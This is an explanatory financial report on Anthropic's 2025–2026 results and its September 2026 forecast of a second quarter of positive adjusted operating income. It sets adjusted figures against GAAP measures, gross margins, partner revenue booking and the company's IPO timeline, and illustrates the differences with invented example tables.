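# Anthropic's second straight profitable quarter: the September 2026 message to investors and what the accounts later showed

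## What Anthropic sells and how its profit is measured

In September 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude artificial intelligence models, told its shareholders that it expected positive "adjusted operating income" for a second quarter in a row. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) traced the news to the Financial Times and CNBC. *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (The Irish Times, 2026) linked the message to worries about cash burn, the rate at which a company spends more cash than it takes in. The same quarter can show a profit on one measure and a loss on another, so whether the claim was right depends on which measure of profit is used.

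### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text and computer code in answer to instructions. Anthropic sells access to Claude by metered usage and by subscription. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the company's listing documents. Metered customers pay by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview with the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The corresponding prices for Fable 5 are $10 and $50.

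Metered revenue depends on how much customers use the models. Rolfes described Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, and he thought it could grow even as prices fell if usage rose fast enough. He cited July data from Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites, in which the average price per token fell 13.6% but volume rose 59%, so spending rose 37%.

According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their own cloud customers. Rijo pointed out that all three also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and that Amazon and Google own stakes in the company.

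Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. This structure does not change the accounting, but it means that profit is not the directors' only legal concern.

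Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the computing capacity it uses to train its models and run them for customers. Serving costs rise and fall with sales, since every answer takes chip time and electricity. Training costs come before a model has earned any revenue, and they depend on how ambitious the next model is. Anthropic also pays its staff, about 5,300 people by Rijo's count, partly in shares. Partners that distribute Claude, including Amazon, take a portion of the revenue.

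### The measures, from revenue down to net income

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the US accounting rules that listed companies must follow in their official accounts. These accounts include an income statement, which starts with revenue and subtracts each type of cost in turn.

**Revenue** is what the company earned from customers in the period. If a customer pays for a year in advance, the company counts the money as revenue only as it delivers the service. **Run-rate revenue** is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. A company that had $2 billion in revenue last month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it has never earned that much in a year. Run rate is not a GAAP figure, and *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from the share-trading platform Augment, warns that companies define it differently. Some scale up recent bookings (signed orders) instead of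 revenue.

**Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, but deciding which costs are direct takes judgment. Chip time spent answering a customer clearly counts. A reseller's cut arguably does too, since the sale would not have happened without it. Training is the contested item. It can be left out as an investment in future products, as software companies do with research, but an AI company has to keep training new models to stay in business, so the cost never goes away. The gross margin that circulated in September left out both training and payments to partners. Before the accounts came out, Rolfes counted everything he could piece together and estimated the margin at about 44%, well below the September figure. He thought Anthropic would need about 70% to meet its long-term obligations. He also said that nobody outside the company knew what it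 cost Anthropic to provide the service.

**Operating income** is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, under GAAP, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. If costs exceed revenue, the result is an operating loss. There is no dispute that these costs include training and **stock-based compensation**, the pay that staff receive in shares. Stock-based compensation uses no cash, and its cost appears in the accounts gradually, so a company may have granted a lot of stock whose cost will only appear in later quarters.

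**Adjusted operating income** is Anthropic's own measure. It is operating income with stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions (such as gifts of shares) added back, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), which cites the company's filing. Dividing it by revenue gives the **adjusted operating margin**. The argument for the measure is that it is closer to the cash the business generates, and that a large donation in one quarter is a poor guide to the next. This argument seems stronger for excluding donations than for excluding stock compensation. Staff expect shares every year, and if Anthropic stopped granting them, it would presumably have to pay more in cash. Granting shares instead passes the cost to existing shareholders, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they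 own.

**Net income**, or net loss, is what remains after every cost and gain. For a young company, the largest item in that figure may have nothing to do with customers. **Convertible notes** are debt that turns into shares, so their accounting value rises with the value of the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explained that when Anthropic's valuation went up, the company had to book a loss on its notes, although it paid out no cash.

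### One invented quarter

Suppose an AI company has the following quarter. The numbers are invented and do not resemble Anthropic's.

| Line | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Compute for serving customers | −25 |
| *Left after direct costs (gross margin 75%)* | *75* |
| Payments to partners | −15 |
| Compute for training | −25 |
| Cash pay and other running costs | −15 |
| *Adjusted operating income (margin 20%)* | *20* |
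| Stock-based compensation | −15 |
| Non-cash charitable contributions | −10 |
| *Operating loss under GAAP* | *−5* |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −45 |
| *Net loss* | *−50* |

From the same accounts, the chief executive can correctly report a gross margin of 75% and adjusted operating income of $20 million, while a sceptic can correctly cite an operating loss of $5 million and a net loss of $50 million. The gross margin also depends on which costs count as direct. It falls to 60% if payments to partners are included, and to 35% if training is included as well.

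Official accounts do not set the lines out in this order. Under GAAP, the ordinary cost lines include stock-based compensation along with salaries. The company therefore calculates the $5 million operating loss first, then adds $15 million and $10 million to reach $20 million. A reader who has only the $20 million figure cannot calculate the operating loss from it.

### Why cash can rise in the same quarter

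**Operating cash flow** is the cash a company receives from customers minus the cash it pays to run the business in a period. Adding the expenses that took no cash ($45 million for the notes, $15 million for stock and $10 million for charity) back to the $50 million net loss gives a positive $20 million. If some customers also paid $10 million in advance for next year's service, that cash would not yet count as revenue, but it would raise operating cash flow to $30 million. After spending $10 million on equipment, the company would end the quarter with $20 million more cash than it had at the start.

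If it also sold $200 million of new shares to private investors, its cash would rise by $220 million. It could pay bills with the extra $200 million, but that money came from investors, so a large cash balance is weak evidence that a business supports itself.

A company can also have positive adjusted operating income while burning cash. If the company in the example bought $60 million of chips instead of $10 million of equipment, its operating cash flow would still be $30 million, but it would burn $30 million of cash, because cash burn includes investment as well as running costs. Its adjusted operating income would still be close to $20 million, because accountants spread the price of the chips over the years in which the company uses them. So even an accurate forecast of positive adjusted operating income is not enough to show whether a company will burn cash. This matters for Anthropic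 in particular. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that the company had mostly rented its capacity but was starting in some cases to buy the chips itself, and that chips and related gear make up around 80% of a data center's cost.

**Compute commitments** are signed but unpaid contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. They would not appear in the table for the invented quarter. They become costs when the capacity arrives, and Tully noted that Anthropic must pay for most of what it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Its customers mostly pay by use and have not made a matching commitment to buy from Anthropic.

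### How a US listing works

A company preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, can ask SEC staff to review a draft S-1 confidentially. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires the company to commit to filing it publicly at least 15 days before any roadshow, the presentations at which executives and banks pitch the shares to investors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, whose lawyers appear on the cover of Anthropic's S-1, describes the same condition in its guide to a later version of the procedure.

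On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted such a draft. The notice gave no price or number of shares. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reported at the time that the submission gave Anthropic the option of going public once the SEC had finished its review.

The public S-1 followed on October 26, with the price range and share count still blank. Companies fill in these details by amendment, and they add newer accounts if a quarter has ended in the meantime. According to Sacra, Anthropic's first amendment, on November 2, brought the financial statements up to September 30. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, had a price range and a number of shares on its cover, with a warning that the information was incomplete and might change. The cover also carries a notice that the SEC has neither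 approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus. The SEC reviews a company's disclosure and leaves investors to judge the quality of the business.

Pricing is the last step. The company and its banks set the price once they know how much demand there is, the SEC declares the registration effective, and trading can start. Anthropic (2026) announced its price on November 18, the day the registration took effect, and expected its shares to begin trading on Nasdaq the next morning.

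### Why the September claim came through the press

In mid-September Anthropic was still in the confidential stage. US securities law generally forbids a company to offer its shares before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and an upbeat public forecast of profit could look like an offer. Companies tend to say little in this period. For example, Anthropic published its June notice under Rule 135, which permits a bare announcement, and stated in the notice that it was not offering securities for sale.

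Large investors can hear much more. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC issues final rule to expand test the waters communications* (2019) explains that Rule 163B allows any company to talk to big institutions before or after it files, to gauge their interest. The National Law Review's *SEC Adopts New Rule Allowing All Issuers to Test the Waters* adds that the company does not have to file what it tells them. Existing shareholders are another private audience, and according to Dina, they received the September message.

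The public therefore learns only what these listeners pass on to reporters. The Financial Times relied on several people with knowledge of the matter and CNBC on two. Weinberg's article *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* based its account of the non-cash charitable expense on figures that Anthropic had shared with prospective investors. After a private investor meeting at the company's headquarters on October 14, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17 billion last quarter* took its numbers from US media reports. The S-1 did not become public until twelve days later.

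Such reports can be accurate and still not let a reader work out the GAAP result, because they give the adjusted figure without the table that reconciles it to GAAP. In September, Dina could write that the adjusted measure excluded certain costs, but had no published accounts to show how large they were.

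## From heavy losses to a first profitable quarter, 2025 to August 2026

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.14 billion, so it spent about $2.84 for every dollar of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported rounded versions of these results from the listing documents, along with negative operating cash flow of $1.5 billion.

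Sales grew quickly in the second half of 2025. Sacra gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months and $4.585 billion for the whole year, which leaves about $2.04 billion for the last quarter. But compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months, or $1.72 per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). That is roughly twice its revenue for the year, but the figures are compatible because sales were rising. Annualized revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was about $8.2 billion, and a run rate taken from the end of that quarter would be higher.

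### What Anthropic expected in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic told investors not to expect annual profits before 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*. Several reports in May 2026 compared that date with the coming profitable quarter, which somewhat overstated Anthropic's progress by making it look about two years ahead of its forecast. A full year of profit is harder to achieve than one profitable quarter, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* mentions a warning from Anthropic that it might not stay profitable through 2026 because it planned to spend more on computing infrastructure. Still, investors who believed the 2025 guidance would not have expected a profit on this scale by mid-2026.

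Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was bolder about sales. In a December 2025 interview, he said he thought Anthropic's revenue could pass that of its rival OpenAI within a year (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). He also said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. By August 2026, Anthropic's reported run rate was higher than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), though the two companies may calculate the figure differently.

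### The first quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. Reports in May gave it as $4.8 billion. They did not give the operating loss, but the later filings make it possible to work it out. Nolan reported an operating loss of $693 million for the six months to June, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gave an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. The first quarter is the difference:

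−$693 million − $974 million = −$1,667 million

Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the quarter before its first profitable one. That was 35 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $1.84 in the first half of 2025, because revenue had grown faster than costs.

The growth also surprised Anthropic. Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue* (2026) quotes Amodei telling a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and had seen 80-fold growth in the first quarter. The 80-fold figure is presumably an annual pace, since first-quarter revenue was only about 13 times that of the same quarter in 2025. Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and tripling every quarter for a year would produce 81-fold growth.

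### The May forecast

On May 20 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, $559 million, in the quarter ending in June. The company had given investors these figures during a funding round. Analytics Drift wrote that investors reportedly had 48 hours to say how much they wanted to put in. A forecast that a company makes while selling shares deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic also had a strong reason not to miss this one, because a public listing was expected within months.

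The next day, the technology writer Ed Zitron attacked the story in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, criticizing the Journal for describing a quarter that still had weeks to run with such certainty. The objection was reasonable in principle, but a good part of the revenue had already come in. Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue for 2026 had reached $10 billion. Subtracting the first quarter leaves more than $5 billion, about half the forecast, with about six weeks left and sales still accelerating.

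On May 28 Anthropic closed its Series H funding round, raising $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new investment. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. The valuation was about two and a half times the $380 billion at which investors had valued the company three and a half months earlier, in February. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), $15 billion of the $65 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon.

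Four days later, on June 1, Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing with the SEC. Garfinkle called such a filing "still a maybe", since a company can withdraw it at any time without the public finding out. Going early had some advantage for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) argued that whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed first would set the benchmark for valuing the other.

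By then the May revenue forecast already looked low. Anthropic had announced with the funding round that its run rate had passed $47 billion, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026) converted to $11.75 billion a quarter. SiliconANGLE also said, citing CNBC's sources, that Anthropic had to exceed the $10.9 billion in revenue to make any profit. This conflicts with the other reports, which paired the same revenue with a $559 million profit.

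### Why sales grew so fast

Most accounts of the growth start with coding. Claude Code is an "agentic" programming tool, meaning a developer can give it a task and it will read files, write code and run tests over many steps with little supervision. The Decoder named Anthropic's coding tools as the main driver of growth, followed by other work that Claude does on its own for longer periods. Futurum Group called Claude Code the fastest-growing product in Anthropic's history, with $1 billion of annualized revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025.

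Claude Code's own sales may explain less of the increase than this suggests. SiliconANGLE's latest figure for Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, about a twentieth of Anthropic's run rate in May. That figure is a minimum and was probably out of date by May, so the true share could have been much larger. Developers also pay for Claude through other companies' programming tools, and Anthropic would count that money as ordinary metered sales of its models. Coding could therefore be the main use of Claude even if Claude Code is not Anthropic's main product.

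The number of business customers paying over $1 million a year also rose, from about 500 in February 2026 to more than 1,000 in April, according to Analytics Drift. SiliconANGLE noted that there had been a few dozen two years earlier. The drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb became a customer in May and planned to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees for work such as drug discovery and regulatory documents.

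Usage-based pricing quickly turned this heavier use into revenue. Sacra reports that usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest. Usage charges grow as customers use the product more, while a fixed fee per employee leaves the supplier to cover the added cost. Agents can multiply a company's bill without any increase in staff, because a single task can involve many calls to the model.

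Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as spending nothing. If Anthropic uses it that way, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and most of its growth would have come from them rather than new ones.

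Customers also faced a less visible price increase. Opus 4.7, the main Claude model in May, cost the same per token as its predecessor but used a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The Decoder reported that the same text could produce up to 47% more tokens. Actual bills rose less. The developer Abhishek Ray calculated an increase of roughly 20 to 30% for a long example session, and an analysis by OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, found 12 to 27% for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. The increase helped revenue, but its effect on profit is harder to judge because processing more tokens also takes more computing.

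### Why costs grew more slowly

According to the May figures, Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, which would leave more of each dollar for other costs and profit.

The filed accounts show a larger improvement. Sacra gives second-quarter revenue as 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, which puts that expense at about $5.6 billion. The same expense was about $8.9 billion for the half-year, leaving $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Subtracting this expense and the operating result from revenue gives all other running costs.

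| $ billion | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 3.4 | about 5.6 |
| Other running costs | about 3.0 | about 5.0 |
| Operating income under GAAP | −1.67 | 0.97 |

On these figures, Anthropic spent about 72 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, very close to the Journal's number, and 48 cents in the second. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the two quarters. About 32 cents of each extra dollar went on additional compute and about 30 cents on other costs. The remaining amount, a little under 40 cents, was enough to turn the loss into a profit.

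This is partly because training costs do not rise with sales in the same quarter, and Anthropic cannot hire staff as fast as customer use can grow. When revenue more than doubles in three months, training and staff costs take up a smaller share of it.

Demand also exceeded Anthropic's capacity at times, The Decoder reported, and the company restricted some users' access. A supplier that is turning work away has few idle chips to pay for. The Decoder also pointed to cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, and to the lack of a large free consumer service like OpenAI's. Both would make Anthropic's costs lower than OpenAI's, but Anthropic presumably already had these advantages in the earlier quarter, so they do less to explain a sudden change from one quarter to the next.

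A contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, may have helped more directly. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with a discount in May and June while the capacity came online. Analytics Drift argued that the first profit therefore coincided with a temporary reduction in Anthropic's largest compute bill. Two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 22% would have equaled the forecast profit of $559 million.

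Anthropic paid the discounted price while it did not yet have all the capacity, so the discount at least partly reflected that it was getting less. Accounting rules may also have reduced the discount's effect on profit. GAAP often requires a company to spread the price of a lease evenly over its term, so a discount in the first two months lowers the cash payments in those months by more than it lowers the reported cost. It is hard to say how much of the quarter's profit came from the discount without knowing its size and how Anthropic accounted for it.

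### The August report, and whether the measure had changed

In mid-August Bloomberg obtained documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported preliminary revenue above $11.5 billion for the quarter, up from $787 million a year earlier, and positive adjusted operating income. It gave no amount for that income and warned that the figures could change. Final revenue was $11.555 billion.

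Until then, investors had to rely mostly on run rates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, considered the completed quarter the main news and checked it against the run rate from May. Four quarters at $11.5 billion make $46 billion, close to the $47 billion that Anthropic had announced. The match is reassuring, although a run rate from the middle of a fast-growing quarter should be close to the quarter's average anyway. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic was telling investors to expect a run rate of more than $50 billion by the end of July. But by then it was above $65 billion, according to Axios.

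Most reports of the May forecast used the term "operating profit", while the August documents used "adjusted operating income". These are different measures under GAAP, so one could read the change as a retreat to an easier test.

The evidence is against that reading. PYMNTS noted in May that the $559 million included the cost of training models but excluded stock-based compensation, so it was already an adjusted figure. In a Reuters Breakingviews column, *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok called it "adjusted operating profit". It seems likely that Anthropic used the same measure, or nearly the same one, throughout, and that headline writers left out the word "adjusted".

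Some doubt remains about what the profit figure in the May reports left out. The definition in the later filing also excludes non-cash charitable contributions, which those reports did not mention. Analytics Drift pointed out that the Journal itself was unsure what accounting methods Anthropic had used. Zitron took the figure to be EBITDA, which also leaves out interest, tax and the gradual write-down of equipment.

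How far Anthropic beat its forecast depends on the measure of profit. Nolan reported an adjusted operating margin of 19% for the second quarter, up from −13% in the first, which works out to about $2.2 billion. If the $559 million forecast in May used the same definition, Anthropic made almost four times the profit it had forecast. Revenue was only about $0.65 billion higher than expected, so costs must have been around $1 billion lower. Compute accounts for roughly half of that saving. Operating income in the official accounts exceeded the forecast by much less.

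The May forecast of $559 million was probably not a forecast of GAAP profit. Anthropic excluded about $1.2 billion of costs from its adjusted figure in the second quarter, and subtracting them from the forecast gives an operating loss of more than $600 million. Anthropic did make a GAAP operating profit, but only because it far exceeded that forecast.

### Doubts about whether the profit would last

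Many commentators accepted the figures but doubted that such results would continue. Kwok thought it dangerous to infer that demand would last, and saw early signs of fatigue with AI among companies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organizations had already cut back because their usage-based bills were too high. This pricing had let revenue grow quickly, but revenue could also fall quickly because customers can reduce their spending by sending fewer requests.

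Others expected costs to catch up with revenue. The Next Web considered the forecast margin of about 5% thin for a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* said that further profitable quarters would be surprising. It cited Anthropic's outages and the investments of $25 billion from Amazon and $40 billion from Google, which required Anthropic to spend some of the money on those companies' cloud services. The actual second-quarter margin was high enough to settle the concern that it would be thin that quarter, but costs could still rise because Anthropic was not yet paying full price for much of the new capacity.

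In a Fortune article on August 14, *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, Gerut (2026) warned of a different problem, that net income could be substantially lower than operating profit after interest and tax. The warning was correct, although the largest part of the gap in Anthropic's later accounts came from the rising value of its convertible notes rather than from interest or tax.

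Gerut also compared the company's profit with the $2 trillion valuation some of its backers hoped for. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. At those ratios, Anthropic would need an annual profit of $59 billion to $79 billion. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, which researches share listings, told Gerut that coming close to an operating profit would at least make the valuation seem less crazy.

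Evan Schlossman, whose fund Neostellar Capital holds a stake in OpenAI, wanted to know how Anthropic would obtain its compute over the next 18 to 24 months, and whether its leases were short or long. Long leases make costs predictable, but Gerut explained that a company with short ones can face sudden cost increases and depend on another firm's pricing.

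## The September 2026 message to investors

On Sunday, September 13, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic expected positive adjusted operating income for the July–September quarter, as in the previous quarter. The Irish Times carried the story the next day. According to Dina, the FT cited several people with knowledge of the matter, and CNBC reported the same expectation on Monday from two people familiar with it. *IPO在即，Anthropic连续两季度盈利*, an article by Dong Jing on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, said that only a small group of shareholders had received the message. The FT's and CNBC's sources may therefore have been repeating the same briefing, so CNBC's report is weaker confirmation than it looks.

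Anthropic claimed only that it expected the figure to be above zero, and the reports gave no amount. Some of the coverage went further. The Irish Times wrote in its headline that Anthropic had told investors it would be "profitable", without the word "adjusted", and Dong's summary treated the second positive quarter as already achieved, although the quarter had 17 days left.

The forecast was still fairly safe. More than four-fifths of the quarter had passed, and sales were far above their spring level. Dina, citing CNBC, put annualized revenue at $65 billion in July, about seven times the figure a year earlier. That is $16.25 billion a quarter, $4.7 billion more than second-quarter revenue. Anthropic's adjusted costs had been about $9.4 billion in the second quarter, according to the accounts it filed later. Even if sales had stopped growing in July, those costs would have had to rise by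 almost three-quarters in three months to wipe out the adjusted profit.

Outsiders could not do this calculation in September because Anthropic had published no accounts. A week before the FT story, AllMind noted that the latest run rate Anthropic itself had stated was May's $47 billion. In an interview with Morningstar that month, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes listed what investors still lacked: audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and the share of revenue that came from the largest customers. Of these, the September reports supplied only a version of the gross margin. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the quarter ended in an operating loss under GAAP, although the adjusted figure was positive.

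Reporters also disagreed about what "adjusted" meant. According to Dina, Bloomberg described the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items. Dong and the Greek business site Sofokleousin, which summarized the FT story, both named stock-based compensation. The difference matters because stock-based compensation recurs every quarter, whereas a reader who had only Bloomberg's description would have expected the GAAP result to catch up with the adjusted one once the unusual items had passed. Anthropic's later definition excludes two costs, of which only the charitable contributions come close to being exceptional.

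### The 80% gross margin

The FT also reported that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80%, before deducting the revenue it shares with distribution partners such as Amazon and the cost of training its models. In June, Futurum Group had put the margin at roughly 50% and cited internal projections in which it reached 77% by 2028. If the September figure had used the same definition, Anthropic would have passed its 2028 projection in about three months. A change of definition more likely explains most of the jump.

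In a June note for PitchBook, Rolfes had estimated a second-quarter margin of about 44%. He subtracted the 56 cents that Anthropic expected to spend on compute per dollar of revenue, so his estimate counts all compute, including training, as a direct cost.

The later filings allow a check. Anthropic had $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the figures that Sacra took from the amended prospectus imply $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expense:

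1 − 8.95 / 16.29 ≈ 45%

The close match with Rolfes's estimate is partly luck, because the half-year figure averages a first quarter in which about 28% of revenue was left after compute and a second in which about 52% was left. The 44% should be compared with the second quarter's 52%, so Rolfes was too pessimistic about that quarter. Sacra also warned that the share of revenue left after compute does not establish a gross margin, since the compute expense includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests.

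A margin above 80% and a remainder of 52% of revenue after all compute expense can both be correct if most of that expense was for work other than serving customers. If the 80% margin applied to the second quarter, direct costs were at most 20% of the $11.56 billion in revenue, or $2.3 billion. Total compute expense was about $5.6 billion, so at least $3.2 billion of it, nearly 60%, went on training and other work that the September margin excluded.

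The same assumption shows roughly where $100 of second-quarter revenue went. The range for partners comes from an estimate in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

| Use of $100 of revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Direct cost of serving customers | at most $20 |
| Other compute, mainly training | at least $28 |
| Partners' share | $6 to $10 |
| Cash pay and other running costs | $23 to $27 |
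| *Adjusted operating income* | *$19* |

Training and staff costs therefore account for most of the gap between the 80% margin and the 19% adjusted operating margin. The September profit claim included both costs, except pay in shares, so it was a stricter measure than the gross margin reported alongside it.

For Anthropic, a margin above 80% is good evidence against the common suspicion that AI companies lose money on every answer and lose more as they grow. Serving one more dollar of demand would cost it less than 20 cents plus any partner's share. The margin is poor evidence about whether the whole company is profitable, because it leaves out training. The lower margin seems a better starting point for forecasting long-run profit, though it also excludes payments to partners.

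After the prospectus became public in October, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discussed a higher margin than September's "above 80%". The two figures are compatible if they exclude the same costs.

### Gross and net booking of partner sales

In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) found from the amended prospectus that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so how Anthropic records these sales visibly affects its figures.

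Anthropic books sales through cloud providers gross. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. Under net booking, it would record only the part it keeps. Futurum Group reported that Anthropic lists the providers' cut under sales and marketing. Companies subtract those costs after calculating gross margin, so the margin can be stated "before" revenue sharing.

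GAAP permits either method, depending on whether a company is the principal or the agent in the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and the cloud providers its sales channels. OpenAI takes the opposite view of its sales through Microsoft's cloud and, according to Futurum Group, counts only its share, about 20 cents per dollar. McKenna said two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they made to the SEC.

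A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower the company's revenue by about 6 to 10%. The example below uses 8% and a serving cost of $20. The other numbers are invented.

| | Gross booking, cut as a marketing cost | Gross booking, cut as a direct cost | Net booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Serving cost | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Partners' cut as a direct cost | none | −8 | none |
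| *Gross profit* | *80* | *72* | *72* |
| *Gross margin* | *80%* | *72%* | *78%* |
| Partners' cut as a marketing cost | −8 | none | none |
| Training and all other costs | −62 | −62 | −62 |
| *Operating income* | *10* | *10* | *10* |

Operating income is $10 in every column, because the partner keeps the same $8 whichever line it appears on. The booking method therefore did not affect whether Anthropic's expectation of an adjusted profit was right, but it does change the margins. Net booking would lower the gross margin from 80% to 78%, since revenue falls along with gross profit, and raise the operating margin from 10% to about 11%. Keeping the full revenue and moving the partner's cut into direct costs would lower the gross margin more, to 72%.

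Gross booking also makes a valuation look lower as a multiple of revenue, and it widens Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the time, and OpenAI said it was on track to pass $40 billion. Axios calculated that Anthropic would still have been $19 billion to $21 billion ahead with net booking, so the accounting explains at most a quarter of the gap.

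Outsiders cannot work out the partners' terms precisely. Strauss and O'Reilly complained that Anthropic disclosed neither what it paid each cloud company nor how much it earned through each. As a rough limit from the available figures, if partners bring in more than 40% of total revenue and their cut is no more than 10% of total revenue, they keep on average less than 25 cents of each dollar they sell.

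### Why investors worried about cash

The FT presented the message as an attempt to ease concern about cash burn, and investors had reason to be concerned. Rolfes wrote in June that Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion and had not yet produced any cumulative free cash flow, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment. Futurum Group reported that Anthropic's own projections showed cash flow turning positive only in 2027 or 2028.

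The convenient timing of the first profitable quarter had left doubts about whether the profit would last. Besides the SpaceX discount, Rolfes pointed to a funding round that had just closed and a listing that would benefit from good results. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, said the profit might be temporary because Anthropic had been slower than OpenAI to sign very large data center deals, so those costs had yet to arrive.

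Rolfes called the third quarter the real test because the SpaceX discount would have ended by then. The September message was about that quarter. A second profitable quarter, at full price, would be decent evidence that the discount had not produced the first one.

Rolfes had asked for evidence on whether compute kept taking a smaller share of revenue. A second profitable quarter would not quite show that, because fast growth can keep adjusted operating income above zero even while compute's share rises, and the September reports gave no figure for that share. Adjusted operating income also leaves out money spent on buying chips, so investors worried about cash were given a related measure rather than cash itself.

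### The listing and the contrast with OpenAI

Anthropic had just chosen Nasdaq, and Dina reported that a listing was widely expected as soon as October. The company hoped to match or beat the record $86.3 billion that SpaceX had raised in its offering. A person familiar with the plans said the listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion or more, about twice its $965 billion valuation in May. A $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times July's annualized revenue, or 43 times the $47 billion that Anthropic itself had published.

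Such a price made sense only to buyers who expected growth to continue. Dong said investors thought annualized revenue would reach $120 billion by the end of 2026 and nearly three times that a year later. Joey Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said competitors would find it extremely hard to catch up if Anthropic could sustain its margins and growth.

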